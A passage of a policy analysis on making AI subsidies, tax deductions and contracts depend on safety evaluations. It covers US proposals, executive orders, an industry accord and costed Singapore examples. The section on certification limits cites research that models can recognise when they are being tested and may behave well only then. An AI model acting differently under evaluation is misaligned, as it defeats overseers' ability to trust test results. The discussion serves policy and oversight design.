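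It is unclear whether the credit would cover all of that spending or only the increase. A developer that spent $100 million last year and $120 million this year would get $30 million on the first reading and $5 million on the second. The first reading creates a cliff, because the same developer would get nothing if it spent $99 million this year but about $25 million if it spent $101 million. On either reading, spending more this year makes the credit harder to earn next year.

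The eligible research covers eight broad areas, including data privacy and "Human-AI Collaboration", so a developer could probably count much of its ordinary product work as eligible. The developer would also have to publish a policy explaining how it assesses risks, responds to incidents and keeps humans in control, but the proposal includes no outside check on whether it follows the policy.

Axios reported in March 2025 that the group would ask Republicans to put the credit in that year's budget bill. Congress passed the bill in July without it.

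### Conditions from a group that opposes the subsidy

The AI Now Institute's proposed conditions are about data centres, although the paper's title refers to all federal investment in AI. None of them requires anyone to test an AI model. A company receiving support could not buy back its shares for a set period or pay any senior executive more than $5 million a year until comprehensive regulation was in place. It would also have to run on renewable energy at all hours and report energy and water use every month.

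The institute would prefer to repeal these subsidies, so it has little reason to worry if companies turn the money down. A government that wants more firms to use AI does have to worry about that, and Ezra Klein's objection to the semiconductor grants could also be made to a list this long.

The AI Now Institute's enforcement rules would be more useful in an AI adoption scheme. Officials would rely on independent data, such as audited electricity bills, rather than accept a company's own statement as proof. They would also claw back money automatically and in proportion to the breach. If a firm with a $20,000 grant broke one of four equally weighted terms, it would repay $5,000, an amount it could calculate before applying.

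### Voluntary tests with no money attached

*Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June, arranges for the US government to examine some powerful AI models before release, but makes no contract or subsidy depend on the examination. The National Security Agency (NSA) measures how well models can carry out cyberattacks and decides which ones count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to selected partners. The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence. Its only provision on grants asks officials to look for existing money that could go to applicants building AI tools to find software flaws.

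The benchmark is classified. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that the administration had finalised the voluntary framework by 3 August, but the official who confirmed this gave no details of its contents. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller AI companies were unhappy about the secrecy. If the government ever made passing the benchmark a condition of a contract, suppliers could not estimate what it would cost them.

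The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the NSA's director both set the standard and decide which models meet it. It proposes that federally funded research centres act as independent assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and take no money from the developers they would assess. A subsidy scheme could use them for the same reasons.

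At the end of September, the heads of six companies signed an accord with the White House. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, lists them as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Each company promised four layers of control, according to Edwards (2026), in *Trump Signs ‘Super Intelligence’ Executive Order, Industry Accord*:

- monitoring of its models during training and use
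- an internal team that confirms the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent board committee that receives the results and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes the accord as a step towards self-regulation but thinks it leaves important questions open. The accord goes further than the June order in one respect, because an outside auditor examines the company's safeguards as well as the model's hacking ability. However, a company that dismissed its auditor would risk its reputation but not a contract.

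The accord could still make a later condition cheaper for its six signatories, who would pay little extra if the government required every AI supplier to have an outside audit. A smaller developer would have to find and pay an auditor for the first time, so the condition could strengthen the largest companies' position.

### Bills in Congress

Press reports from autumn 2026 describe attempts in Congress to regulate AI directly rather than through public money. A Senate draft would have given AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Talks between the parties had stalled by 29 September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Senator Mark Warner then tried to pass an AI safety bill, but a Republican objection blocked it. Warner promised to keep trying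 (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*).

Tax relief proposals have got no further. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will either the U.S. or UK enact a law granting tax incentives* notes that no US bill offering tax incentives for AI security audits had got beyond the proposal stage by March 2026. The stalled defence bill would help small contractors pay for cybersecurity assessments only.

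### Whether anyone can certify that AI is safe

The most serious objection to these plans is that nobody can yet certify an AI system as safe with much confidence. A government that pays for certified AI would be paying for a label that doesn't reliably indicate safety, and customers who trusted the label might supervise the system less.

Recent research strongly supports the objection. For *Measuring What Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for language models. Only about 16 percent of the papers behind these benchmarks used statistical tests to compare models, so some of the reported differences may be due to chance. Arbel concedes that scores on many safety benchmarks also rise with a model's general ability. A developer could therefore improve its score by releasing a more capable model that was no safer.

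Models can also recognise tests. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would pick out the test about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people. Newer models are probably better at it. A model that recognises a test could behave well during it and differently when a customer uses it.

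*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance. The first is the best that auditors do today. At the second, auditors would see more confidential information and rely less on the company's word. The third and fourth are not yet feasible, and only the fourth would let auditors rule out serious deception by the company. Several of the researchers work for organisations that assess AI and would benefit from more audits, which makes their admission of these limits more convincing.

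Even a well-designed test leaves some doubt because it can include only so many questions. If a system answers *n* independent test questions without a dangerous error, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. A chatbot that passes 300 questions could still give dangerous answers up to about 1 percent of the time, or about 100 times a month if it handles 10,000 real questions. Passing 3,000 test questions would lower that limit to about 10 a month. These figures assume that the test questions resemble the real ones.

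Arbel's answer is to start with common-sense requirements and update them once or twice a year. Narotzki cites the academic paper's further argument that waiting for perfect measurements would favour spending on capability over safety. Both replies are reasonable if the certificate makes a narrow claim. An evaluator can check, and a pharmacy can use, the claim that "this version gave no dangerous answer to 3,000 questions about medicine doses", but not the claim that "this AI is safe".

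A usage credit could tempt a vendor to cheat on the test, as eClinicalWorks allegedly did with its health records software. The credit would give certified vendors a 10 percent price advantage over their competitors, saving customers $10 million on $100 million of annual sales. Arbel is less persuasive on cheating because his argument is about modest research subsidies. He argues that developers would not bother with elaborate schemes to divert them, especially as they would risk their reputations.

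Certificates would also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks because developers keep changing the model and the software around it. They recommend that findings lapse automatically when a key assumption no longer holds, and that a major release or serious incident trigger a new review. They also want standard terms that stop companies from seeking out a lenient auditor. Some British insulation installers were able to do this with their certification bodies.

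The objection is a good reason not to subsidise a general "safe AI" label, but it is much weaker against paying for a specific test on a named version, provided that customers know what the test did not cover.

### What evaluations cost and who could do them

An evaluation's price depends mostly on what it covers. When the European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in 2021, it estimated that suppliers would pay €3,000 to €7,500 to verify that a high-risk system met the rules. Meeting the rules would cost another €6,000 to €7,000 for a system worth about €170,000. These forecasts predate today's chatbots and agents. The Pentagon's outside check of a small contractor's cybersecurity costs about $105,000, but it is closer in scale to certifying an AI vendor than to testing one chatbot.

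The number of qualified assessors is also uncertain. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues were calling for a programme to accredit auditors of frontier AI, so a government had no agreed register to consult. The RAND Forecasting Initiative cites a British government analysis that found outside AI assessors faced skills shortages and had trouble getting information from developers. The Pentagon had 633 certified assessors for its cybersecurity programme, far fewer than it needed.

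### A costed example from Singapore

Singapore's extra tax deduction is worth 51 percent of what a profitable firm spends on AI, so we can calculate how much testing the subsidy could support.

The tax figures are real, but the testing costs are assumptions:

- An evaluator charges S$2,000 a day.
- Evaluating one firm's own system takes five days and costs S$10,000.
- Certifying a vendor's product takes 100 days and costs S$200,000.
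- The product has 2,000 users in Singapore, and the vendor passes the cost on to them equally, at S$100 each.

| | Firm spending S$50,000 | Firm spending S$5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the extra deduction | S$25,500 | S$2,550 |
| Left after its own evaluation | S$15,500 | −S$7,450 |
| Left after its share of the vendor's certificate | S$25,400 | S$2,450 |

The larger firm would claim the deduction either way. The smaller firm would not pay for its own evaluation, and neither would any other firm spending less than about S$19,600. If all 2,000 users evaluated their own systems, they would spend S$20 million and need about 45 full-time evaluators for a year. Certifying the product once would cost 1 percent as much.

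Tax relief on the evaluation would reduce the smaller firm's loss but not eliminate it. If the tax authority counted the S$10,000 fee as AI spending, the firm would recover 68 percent of it and pay S$3,200. It would still be S$650 worse off than if it had not claimed the extra deduction.

The shared certificate looks cheap largely because the product has so many users:

| Users sharing the cost | Cost per user | Left for a firm spending S$5,000 | Left for a firm spending S$50,000 |
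|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | S$10,000 | −S$7,450 | S$15,500 |
| 100 | S$2,000 | S$550 | S$23,500 |
| 500 | S$400 | S$2,150 | S$25,100 |
| 2,000 | S$100 | S$2,450 | S$25,400 |
| 20,000 | S$10 | S$2,540 | S$25,490 |

If customers spend S$5,000 each, a vendor needs at least 79 of them before each gains more from the deduction than it pays towards the certificate, but only eight if they spend S$50,000 each. The condition would therefore suit popular products and could shut out a start-up that sells specialised software to 20 clinics. Singapore could pay part of a new vendor's testing costs, or recognise certificates from other countries so that users there shared the cost too.

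The vendor also has to pay before it knows how many customers the certificate will bring. If it makes S$3,000 profit on each S$5,000 subscription, it needs 67 extra customers to recover S$200,000. Singapore has offered the AI deduction for only two years of assessment, so some vendors might hesitate, as English builders did.

**Retesting.** If the vendor changed its model every month and needed a full certificate each time, it would cost S$2.4 million a year, or S$1,200 for each of the 2,000 users. A firm spending S$5,000 would keep S$1,350 of its subsidy. With only 500 users, each would owe S$4,800, and the small firms would drop out. If the vendor instead got one full certificate a year and a S$20,000 check on each of the other 11 updates, the total would be S$420,000, or S$210 per user. The lighter check would miss some problems, but the vendor could afford to repeat it whenever the product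 changed.

Singapore could offer a bonus for certification by allowing a 200 percent deduction on any AI product and 400 percent on certified ones. A firm spending S$5,000 would then gain S$850 with an uncertified product and S$2,550 with a certified one. The difference of S$1,700, or 34 percent of the price, would put strong pressure on vendors to get certified. Like the bonus condition on the US clean-energy credit, certification would affect only the extra amount, so firms could still claim the 200 percent deduction if there were too few evaluators at the start.

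The government could also pay for the certificate directly. The evaluator would then work for the government and have less reason to please the vendor. If all 2,000 users spent S$5,000 each, the extra deduction would cost S$5.1 million in lost tax, and paying for the certificate would add about 4 percent to that cost.

### What the user still has to do

A vendor's certificate cannot cover every way customers use the product, so it should name the uses it covers, and each customer should have to confirm that its own use is among them.

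| Duty | The vendor's part | The user's part |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Pay for the test and repeat it after major changes | Check that the certificate covers its version and use |
| Human oversight | Build in a way to correct or stop the system | Give a named person the time and authority to do so |
| Incident reporting | Find the cause, tell the government and warn other customers | Tell the vendor promptly and keep the records |

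Oversight could cost a small firm much more than testing. If an employee whose time costs S$40 an hour spends one hour a week reviewing the system's work, that comes to S$2,080 a year, about 20 times the firm's share of the certificate. A firm that spends S$5,000 on AI would then have S$370 of its subsidy left. A firm that spends S$50,000 and needs ten hours of review a week would have S$4,600 left. Because firms share the certificate, each pays less for testing as more of them use the product, but a firm's review time still grows with the number of decisions it reviews.

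Even these figures may be too low for risky uses. The European Commission estimated in 2021 that human oversight of a high-risk system would cost €5,000 to €8,000 a year, well above the whole S$2,550 subsidy. Requiring this much oversight would needlessly drive away a café that uses AI to write menus. A scheme could require only incident reports for low-risk uses and keep the oversight duty for decisions about matters such as health, credit and jobs. Some firms would review the system's work anyway, so the condition would add only the time needed to prove it.

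If a short form takes half an hour, each incident report costs the firm only S$20 at the same wage. The scheme would have to list reportable failures, with examples, because a shop owner may not realise that a chatbot's invented refund policy counts as an incident. Firms would also need protection for good-faith reports, like that given to defence contractors who report cyber incidents.

### Reusing reports that state laws require

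Large AI developers already have to produce some of the evidence that a subsidy or contract might demand. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 15 days. The same article reports that New York will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, starting on 1 January 2027. Illinois will go further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

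A scheme could accept these documents as proof. A vendor applying for approval in Singapore, or bidding for a US contract, would attach the developer's published framework and its latest audit. After a serious incident, the developer would send the scheme a copy of the report filed in New York. GSA's contract clause also gives suppliers 72 hours to report violations, so one internal procedure could meet both deadlines. The extra cost to the developer would be small.

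Reused reports would cover only part of what a subsidy scheme needs. The state laws apply to the companies that build the most powerful models, while many vendors in an adoption scheme build products on top of another company's model. The laws also focus on the most severe risks. A developer might have to report that someone had stolen its model, but probably not that a recruitment tool built on the model had rejected qualified applicants. The scheme would still need its own test of the product and its own reports from users.

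Congress could also end the state reporting requirements. The Senate draft that Stan describes would override state AI laws, while Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies want federal rules to set a minimum that states can exceed. A scheme that required only "compliance with California law" could suddenly lose its condition. It would be safer to write the required contents and deadlines into the grant or contract, and to accept a state report as one way of meeting them.
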